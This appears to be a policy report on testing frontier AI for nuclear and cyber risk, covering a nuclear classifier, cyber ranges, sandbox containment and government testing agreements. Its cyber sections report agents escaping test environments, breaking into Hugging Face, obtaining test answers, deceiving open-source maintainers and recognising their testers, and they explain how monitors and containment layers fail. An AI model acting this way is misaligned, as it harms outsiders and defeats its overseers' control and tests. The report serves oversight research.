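These margins also hold only if Anthropic scored the final classifier on fresh prompts, which it may not have done. Anthropic describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement, and Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the two sets overlapped, the scores are probably too high. Testers use separate questions for elicitation and for the final score to avoid the same problem.

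### Flags in real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic and announced it in August 2025. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how rare harmful conversations are. Anthropic has not said how rare they are or given the false-alarm rate on real traffic, so the following calculations use assumed numbers.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 94.8% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. A million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The table shows how that share changes with the false-alarm rate.

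| Assumed false-alarm rate | False flags per million conversations | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | about 35,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90% |

The 3.5% rate is almost certainly too high for traffic as a whole. The harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, whereas most conversations with Claude are about other subjects and are unlikely to trigger the classifier. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned a nuclear subject, and the classifier wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones but no conversations on other subjects, it would raise about 32 false flags per million conversations, and 75% of all its flags would be correct.

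That share would fall whenever nuclear weapons were in the news. If harmless nuclear conversations became ten times as common, the same classifier would produce about 315 false flags, and only 23% of all flags would be correct. Something similar happened after deployment, when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic concedes that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data does not capture well.

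It caught these mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that people were discussing current events. A second check can make a poor first filter useful. If the second check in the 9% example kept 95% of the real flags and cleared 95% of the false ones, about 90 real flags and 50 false ones would remain, so 64% would be real. How high that share needs to be depends on what the company does with a flag. A list that is mostly false alarms can help a company decide which conversations to examine, but it would be a bad basis for closing accounts.

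The chance of missing a malicious user depends on how much traffic is monitored as well as on the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic did not say what percentage of traffic it monitored. If it monitored a random 10% of conversations, the chance of flagging any one harmful conversation was about 9.5%. Someone who had ten such conversations would have about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming that the classifier's misses were independent.

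In a small blind test, the classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who were doing routine testing and did not know it was running. Anthropic gives no count, and prompts written to look worrying are probably easier to catch than those of a cautious user.

### Whether Claude has anything to give away

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which researches AI policy, has a background in nuclear safety and rejects the project's premise. According to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she regards the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

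But a model may be able to work out things it has not read. Biden's memorandum noted that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data, and it told defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider what this meant for declassification. Filling gaps in a redacted document is far easier than designing a weapon, but it shows that keeping secrets out of the training data does not guarantee that a model can't infer them. The Los Alamos argument about machine search, described earlier, supports the same conclusion, and Khlaaf's objection gets weaker as models get better at original reasoning.

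The classifier can also help Anthropic find people who seem to be trying to develop a weapon, who may be worth investigating even if Claude's answers were nonsense. Anthropic deployed it as part of its system for identifying misuse. It is imperfect for this purpose. Axios points out that providers can find it hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb, and the two may ask very similar questions.

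Khlaaf's criticism damages the public claims about the classifier more than the classifier itself. Detecting worrying questions does not show that the answers would have been dangerous, or that the filter has made a nuclear attack less likely. NNSA's red teaming should have revealed whether Claude knew anything worth protecting, but the findings are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the classifier is needed.

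### Theft and sabotage

Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards. The Forum's nuclear security update of January 2026 mostly covers a different threat, that someone could get into civilian nuclear facilities and obtain material for a weapon. The update draws on workshops that the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Experts there said that progress on AI and nuclear risk was difficult without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information, so the Forum concentrated on these steps, which come before building a weapon.

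The experts considered the most severe outcomes to be the theft of enough material for a nuclear device and sabotage that caused a massive release of radiation. They thought AI could in theory help attackers piece together scattered public information about a site, plan an attack or deceive staff. The Forum calls these findings preliminary.

The change of subject makes sense, because access to material is the main obstacle for anyone who wants a nuclear weapon, but it only partly avoids the problem of secrecy. The Forum writes that looking at facilities and materials avoids the need for classified information, yet the same update lists security protocols, weak points in facilities and threat scenarios as often sensitive or classified. The tests it proposes use none of this information, so they may miss the most realistic attacks.

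Anthropic's classifier may not help much against theft and sabotage. NNSA chose its indicators to pick out weapons development, and someone planning to sabotage a power station might never mention a weapon. The Forum says it is hard to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful in isolation from threats to infrastructure. It suggests that testing and strengthening the defences of nuclear sites may be more appropriate than concentrating on what AI models can do. It also mentions several safeguards, including classifiers, removing information from models, and limiting how much sensitive information is public.

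### NNSA and the companies since then

An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the classifier, but none appears to have announced doing so. NNSA's published work with other developers is mostly about using AI in NNSA's own laboratories. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would give about 15,000 national laboratory scientists access to its models. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that the work would include reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would review some of the uses.

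Employing people with clearances partly solves the secrecy problem. These employees can see how their company's model handles secret material, but they cannot share what they learn with colleagues without clearances, who may be the ones building the safeguards. When NNSA announced that OpenAI's models were running on the classified Venado supercomputer, it described the purpose as speeding up research, not testing for misuse.

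In a request for information with a deadline of 23 January 2026, NNSA asked industry about developing AI on classified systems, preparing training data and forming partnerships. It wants "self-improving AI models for advanced physics and engineering". Khlaaf's objection would not apply to a model trained on classified weapons data, because that model would contain secrets.

NNSA's partnership with Anthropic has since run into a dispute unrelated to misuse testing. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with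 Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

Anthropic runs the classifier on its own traffic and can continue without the government, but NNSA's contribution would be harder to replace. More capable models may require new indicators, and only experts with clearances can judge whether the old list is still sufficient. These experts would also need access to Claude for any further red teaming, and it is unclear whether testing a model counts as using it under Trump's order. The outcome of the department's review does not appear to be public.

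## Cyber tests and the containment they need

Cyber tests don't need an expert with a security clearance to mark the answers, because the model either gets into the target computer or it doesn't. But they are the most dangerous tests to run, since a model that can break into a practice machine may be able to break into a real one.

### Single challenges and simulated networks

The simpler kind of cyber test is a single challenge called "capture the flag". Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a security flaw, and the model reports the text to show that it got past the flaw. UK AISI tests individual skills with a set of 96 narrow tasks, which cover finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes four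 levels of difficulty. The lowest requires a technical background but little security knowledge, and the highest requires ten or more years of experience. AISI compares new models with old ones on 70 of the tasks. Only eight of those are at the top level, so solving one more raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

A model that does well on narrow tasks has many of the skills an attacker needs, but it may not be able to combine them. To find out, testers build a cyber range, a practice network of vulnerable computers. The model starts with a connection to the network and has to work its way to a distant goal. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company's network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours.

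Ranges reveal differences in reliability that single challenges can hide. If a model had the same independent chance of clearing each of the 32 steps, it would need a 93.1% chance per step to finish one run in ten, and 98.9% to finish seven in ten. It would be hard to tell models with these two success rates apart using a set of 70 single challenges. The figures are only an illustration, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry.

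When a model stalls on a range, testers may not know why. AISI points out that the model may lack a particular hacking skill or be unable to keep to a long plan. Giving it the step where it stalled as a separate challenge would help show which.

### Longer tasks and harder networks

UK AISI tracks progress on narrow tasks by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete. In December 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, Computer Weekly reported. UK AISI found that models by then completed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In May 2026 it reported that the length was doubling every few months, that the doubling was getting faster, and that recent models had beaten its earlier trends. Tech Jacks Solutions gives one of AISI's estimates as 4.7 months but did not check the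 figure against the original. Task length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubled every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

Results on ranges have improved at least as fast. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI then built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the newest result. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it.

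Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy cyber test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

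GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on Zero Energy, which implies a true success rate of at least about 78% on this range, at the 95% confidence level. Zero Energy was AISI's hardest range, so the institute has no published test that shows the limit of the model's ability.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is probably right about the models, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. But they might not do as well against a real company. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but nobody watching for intruders. It was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

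Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the range's defences. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks unaided. Many of those networks may be less secure than Zero Energy.

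Most recent government results are British, partly because the American cyber benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 is classified.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, is an exception. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model privately. CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 23 July, while the weights were still private. Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

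One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning partial credit for earlier stages. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model, scored 24%. K3's score was all partial credit, because it never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. By the rule of three, K3's true rate of complete success on flaws like these is probably below about 7%.

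On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best models finished six and seven. With only ten runs, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But if two models were equally capable, a gap as wide as one against seven would occur only about 2% of the time. If every step had been equally hard, a model that finished one run in ten would have reached only step 12 on average, so the steps that stopped K3 probably came mostly late in the attack.

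The assessment concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. This finding is preliminary and the tests were narrow, because the way the testers had to run K3 limited what they could try.

The findings about safeguards may matter more to defenders than the scores. The American models attempted the attacks with their system-level safeguards disabled for the test, while K3 had its safeguards in place. A customer of an American company would have to get past its filters to get this help, whereas a K3 user would get weaker help with little to block it.

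Defenders now have less time before open models catch up with closed ones. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

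### Why a cyber test can do damage

When a model answers biology questions, it produces text that a person would have to act on before anyone was harmed. In a cyber test, the model often produces commands that a computer runs immediately. These commands would work the same way on a stranger's computer, and testers have usually turned off the filters that would block an attack.

In the summer of 2026, several companies learnt that models had reached real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three such cases, or about one in 47,000, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. In an OpenAI test, the testing firm Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real website. The test environment was supposed to have no internet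 connection but did, and the model attacked the real site.

Correct configuration would have prevented the accidents with Irregular. In a separate OpenAI test, the models found a way out of a closed environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A model that can find new flaws can also find them in the environment meant to contain it, even if that environment is configured correctly.

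### The incident at UK AISI

UK AISI had an incident in the same month, although no agent broke out of its test environment. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a routine comparison of a new range with an existing one, with 122 runs across seven models. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

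In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainers. A maintainer recognised the danger and refused the code. Agents also tried to deceive other members of the public and broke the terms of service of GitHub, which hosts the project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users involved.

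Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, and ordinary customers don't get these versions of the models. These figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the models usually misbehave.

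On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring alerted security staff to unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and nobody had set up monitoring of the test itself.

AISI accepts that its choices helped to cause the incident. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible within the rules, and AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that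 Anthropic, writing about its own three incidents, also blamed the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

AISI could not say whether or when the agents understood that their targets were real. Clearer boundaries might be enough if an agent took the maintainers for characters in an exercise. But if it realised they were real people and carried on, the fault lies deeper in its training, and better instructions might not stop it. The problem is also unlikely to disappear with newer models. On 28 September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

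The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, says that it had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its testing:

- It has tighter controls on internet access. Staff must now justify giving an agent access, which used to be the default on the ranges.
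- It monitors tests as they run, so that it can flag or block an action outside the task.
- It has redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and it checks that each task has a solution within the rules.

The NCSC supported this work, which AISI describes as a first phase. The pause lasted about two months.

### Layers of containment

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for containing agents during training and testing. Under the practices, operators should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the setup, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Testers therefore need several layers of protection, so that one mistake is not enough to cause harm.

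The outermost layer is an isolated network. Testers run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted software environment, often inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within a real one. They cut the network around it off from the internet, or allow traffic only to approved addresses, through a gateway they monitor. Complete isolation is rare because testers still need to collect logs and check who is logging in. OpenAI had its own agents attack the services it had kept connected for these purposes. The agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

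Inside the network, an agent should have only the permissions its task requires. The American guidance also recommends using each machine for a single run and then discarding it. These measures limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do, but they don't detect the misbehaviour.

Live monitoring can detect an escape soon after it happens. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and tested it on a simulation of the same events. The system would have raised an alarm about half an hour after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The test favored the system, since OpenAI already knew what had happened. A new escape in September is better evidence. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

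An agent can do a great deal in 18 minutes, so some monitors act before a person responds. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes Anthropic's system, which checks for attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts someone. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said after the summer's incidents that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

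The model's weights and the test data each need their own protection. Protecting the weights is especially important when the model is unreleased and has had its safeguards removed, because a tester can shut down a misbehaving agent but not a copy running somewhere else. The American guidance singles out the copying of weights as a channel to watch, and Anthropic has cut the number of people and automated accounts with access to weights. Test data needs protection because models can find the answers. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models obtained solutions to the test they were taking, which would have made their scores worthless.

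If three independent layers of containment each stopped 90% of escape attempts, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. At that rate, a company that ran 141,000 tests with one attempt in each would have about 140 escapes. But the layers are seldom independent, because a single network configuration error can weaken several at once. Under the guidance, operators should have people and AI systems attack the controls before a test, and start the test only if senior leaders accept the remaining risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

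### The price in realism

Isolation makes a test less like a real attack, and it can make a model look either less or more capable than it is. UK AISI gave its agents internet access because an agent without an attacker's usual tools may do worse than it could outside the test. In Zero Energy, AISI ran the range on virtual machines inside other virtual machines, where one of the standard Windows defences worked badly. AISI turned that defence off, which made the network easier to attack.

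Monitoring has a similar drawback. If a monitor stops a run because an action looks suspicious, testers may never learn whether the model would have reached the goal by permitted means. An artificial environment also makes it easier for a model to recognise a test. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name and one of its human operators, despite the staff's first attempts to prevent this.

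Testers can recover some of the lost realism by copying common tools and reference material into the closed network. AISI is trying to do something similar with fine-grained controls that would let an agent reach only what its task needs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) rules out live internet access when training the company's most capable models. Training involves far more runs than testing, so the stricter rule makes sense there. For a test that will inform a release decision, a few closely supervised runs with limited access may be worth the risk if the same model has already behaved well in a closed network.

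### Lawrence Livermore's Mjölnir testbed

Lawrence Livermore's Mjölnir AI Testbed, which it developed with the Energy Department's cybersecurity office, tests how well AI models themselves withstand attack. Electricity companies, grid operators, equipment suppliers and researchers upload a model they are considering and then attack it. The testbed measures how easily an attacker could manipulate the model or make it leak information, and lets users compare models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*.

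The model is the target in a Mjölnir test and the attacker on UK AISI's ranges, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. A model could resist every attempt at manipulation and still be a skilled hacker, while a small model that forecasts electricity demand could be easy to fool but unable to attack anything. A utility choosing software for its control room needs results like Mjölnir's, but it needs results from the ranges to judge how well its network would withstand an attacker who uses AI.

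## Agreements between governments and AI companies

Utilities and equipment suppliers bring their own models to Livermore's testbed, but a government team that wants to test a frontier model before release has to get it from the developer. Neither the American centre nor the British one can force a developer to cooperate, so testing before release depends on agreements, nearly all of which are voluntary.

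### What each side supplies and has to protect

The developer supplies the model and the time of staff who know how to run it, and often reduces the model's safeguards so that refusals do not hide its abilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, developers that join the newest federal scheme may also face "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. All of these can be trade secrets, and the model's weights are even more valuable.

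Storing a model in more places creates more opportunities to steal it. CSIS points out that classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but the research and support systems around them are less isolated, and each new partner or cloud connection gives spies another way in. FBI officials have warned that China and other states are targeting American AI companies. The Congressional Research Service adds that federal systems would become a more attractive target if they held sensitive details of many models in one place.

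The government supplies knowledge of real threats, experts with clearances, secure facilities and classified test methods. It has to keep the tests secret. Leaked questions could show an attacker which problems the experts consider important, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to look safe on them. CSIS warns that when AI companies work closely with the weapons laboratories, a foreign spy who wanted only a company's commercial secrets could appear to be scouting nuclear systems. The United States might then retaliate far more harshly than it would against ordinary industrial espionage.

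Secrecy also limits what the company learns from the tests. Testers may be able to tell it that a model did worryingly well, but not which answers worried them. In its work with Anthropic, NNSA addressed this by writing a list of warning signs that it could share, but someone has to write a new list for each subject.

### The legal forms

The simplest form of agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two sides intend to do. It is usually not legally binding, and either side can withdraw. Its advantage is that the parties can rewrite it quickly when the technology changes.

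A cooperative research and development agreement is more like a contract. Congress created these agreements for government-run laboratories in 1986 and extended them to contractor-run laboratories, such as Los Alamos, in 1989. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the company, while the company can also contribute money. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets it gets from the company. It also lets the laboratory withhold new results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the company. An unflattering test result might qualify, so the public may not see it even if it is unclassified. NIST used this type of agreement for the research consortium it built around the AI Safety Institute.

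Executive Order 14409, which set up the newest testing scheme, binds federal agencies but states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a government computer therefore could not sue under the order. It would have to rely on a separate agreement with confidentiality terms, or on a general law such as the one that makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation.

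### CAISI's agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The memoranda of understanding gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover the other frontier developers.

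On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and joint research. Evaluators from other agencies can take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then.

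Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that testing will take place in classified environments. CAISI states only that the agreements "support" such testing, so much of the work may still be unclassified.

The announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no consequence for a bad result. One stated aim is to encourage "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the developer to decide what to do about a finding. The industry welcomed this arrangement. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told Nextgov/FCW in a statement that CAISI was the right home for evaluation and for bringing companies together on a voluntary basis. Microsoft's responsible AI chief, Natasha Crampton, said the centre's expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI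 Models Before Launch*. Crampton may be right about the expertise, but companies also have reason to prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

Anthropic's agreement survived its dispute with the rest of the government. In February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which a federal judge called "Orwellian", as Tom's Hardware reports. CAISI still counted the company among its partners in May. Officials at the Commerce Department, at least, seem to have treated testing a model as different from using it. The future of NNSA's work with Anthropic is less clear, but this is mildly encouraging for it.

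### Executive Order 14409

CBS News reported that Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. According to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, that draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other partners, while some industry officials wanted 14. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 allows up to 30 days and gives the Commerce Secretary a consulting role that was not in the draft.

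The text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four main steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
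3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day window comes before release to the trusted partners, who may have the model for some time before the public does. News reports often describe it as just the last month before release. Participation is voluntary at every step, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a licence or permit for new models.

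The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not be a covered frontier model. A developer's best model for hacking is often also its best for biology, so the government will probably get many of the relevant models anyway. But the order does not direct reviewers to test them on biology or nuclear weapons. The agreements with the Commerce centre are still the main known route for biological and chemical tests, and NNSA's mandate to test models on nuclear weapons is no longer clear.

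### The access terms

The order left the detailed terms to the confidential framework that the administration finalised in the summer, so outsiders know about them only from leaks. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those last two terms. "National security risks" sounds broader than the order's cyber threshold and could let reviewers look at biology as well, but it could equally be a loose description of the same cyber test.

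Models stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of access. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that several agencies share the review. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, but leaves the company less time to fix problems.

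It is unclear whose employees the framework would restrict. Axios reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a striking restriction because companies use their unreleased models heavily for their own work. But the limit may instead apply to government employees, since the order makes the government's access subject to rules on insider risk. Even the companies may find it hard to resolve such questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that the few companies involved were essentially relying on memory to know what the framework contained.

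Thirty days is long enough for some kinds of test but not others. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on biology in eight days. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on UK AISI's hardest cyber range would have taken about eight days back to back if each had lasted as long as the median run. A laboratory trial with novices would take too long, since the participants in Active Site's trial needed eight weeks. Even the 90 days in the rejected draft would have left only about a month to prepare such a trial and analyse the results.

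At least one company, OpenAI, has said publicly that it used the framework. In early September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for a review he called "productive", according to CBS News.

### Outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a separate accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, make an in-house team responsible for internal controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

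The companies in the accord overlap only partly with those that have testing agreements.

| Company | Testing agreement with the Commerce centre, as of May 2026 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes, through Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Meta | None announced | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | None announced | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, since 2024 | Yes |
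| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Yes, through xAI | Yes |

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies' commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The independent board committee should also meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the minimum standards are in place.

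Unlike the government's tests, these audits check whether a company has the controls it promised. This is useful, but a company could pass without anyone learning whether its model can help build a weapon. The company also chooses the auditor. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, counts this as a strength in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* because it avoids the pitfalls of government licensing. But as in financial auditing, an auditor who wants to keep a client has a motive to be lenient. The Cato Institute says the Federal Trade Commission might be able to penalise a company that breaks its promises, because they are public. It also criticises the accord for leaving unclear when and how the government can intervene.

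### The British arrangement

UK AISI depends on voluntary access too, and developers also give it models with their filters off. In 2025 the British government published voluntary memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each covers both cooperation with UK AISI and plans to use the company's products in public services.

The British and American arrangements differ mainly in who runs the tests and who learns about them. UK AISI belongs to a civilian ministry and takes advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of an intelligence agency. Under the US Executive Order 14409, an intelligence agency makes the central decision and the civilian testers are consulted. UK AISI also publishes many of its cyber results and its own mistakes. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, so it can offer companies a great deal of skilled testing. This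 is probably why American developers keep sending it models even though they don't have to.

Funding could make it harder for testers to stay independent in Britain than in America. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new AI Biosecurity Lab up to twice as much money as the government is giving it. If the lab tests those companies' models, they could be supplying up to two-thirds of its funding.

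### When a company declines

The obvious weakness of a voluntary scheme is that a company can stay out, perhaps when it has the most to hide. The Congressional Research Service lists nonparticipation as a potential gap in the order's coverage, along with overly narrow criteria and overly short reviews.

Most of the large American developers have joined so far, partly to keep the government's goodwill. The framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with many members to become an accepted standard of care, so that companies that stay out face informal pressure and damage to their reputation. The government also has stronger tools than voluntary agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration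 required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

This answers the objection but raises another, because a company that could lose government contracts or access to its own market is not choosing entirely freely. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who accused the administration of creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. A formal licence would at least come with published criteria and a right of appeal. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the NSA's threshold, and that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria.

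A framework that relies on goodwill has little influence over a company in Beijing. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open models. Testers don't need an agreement to examine a model that anyone can download. The American and British centres tested K3 even before Moonshot released its weights, but they had no influence over whether Moonshot released them.

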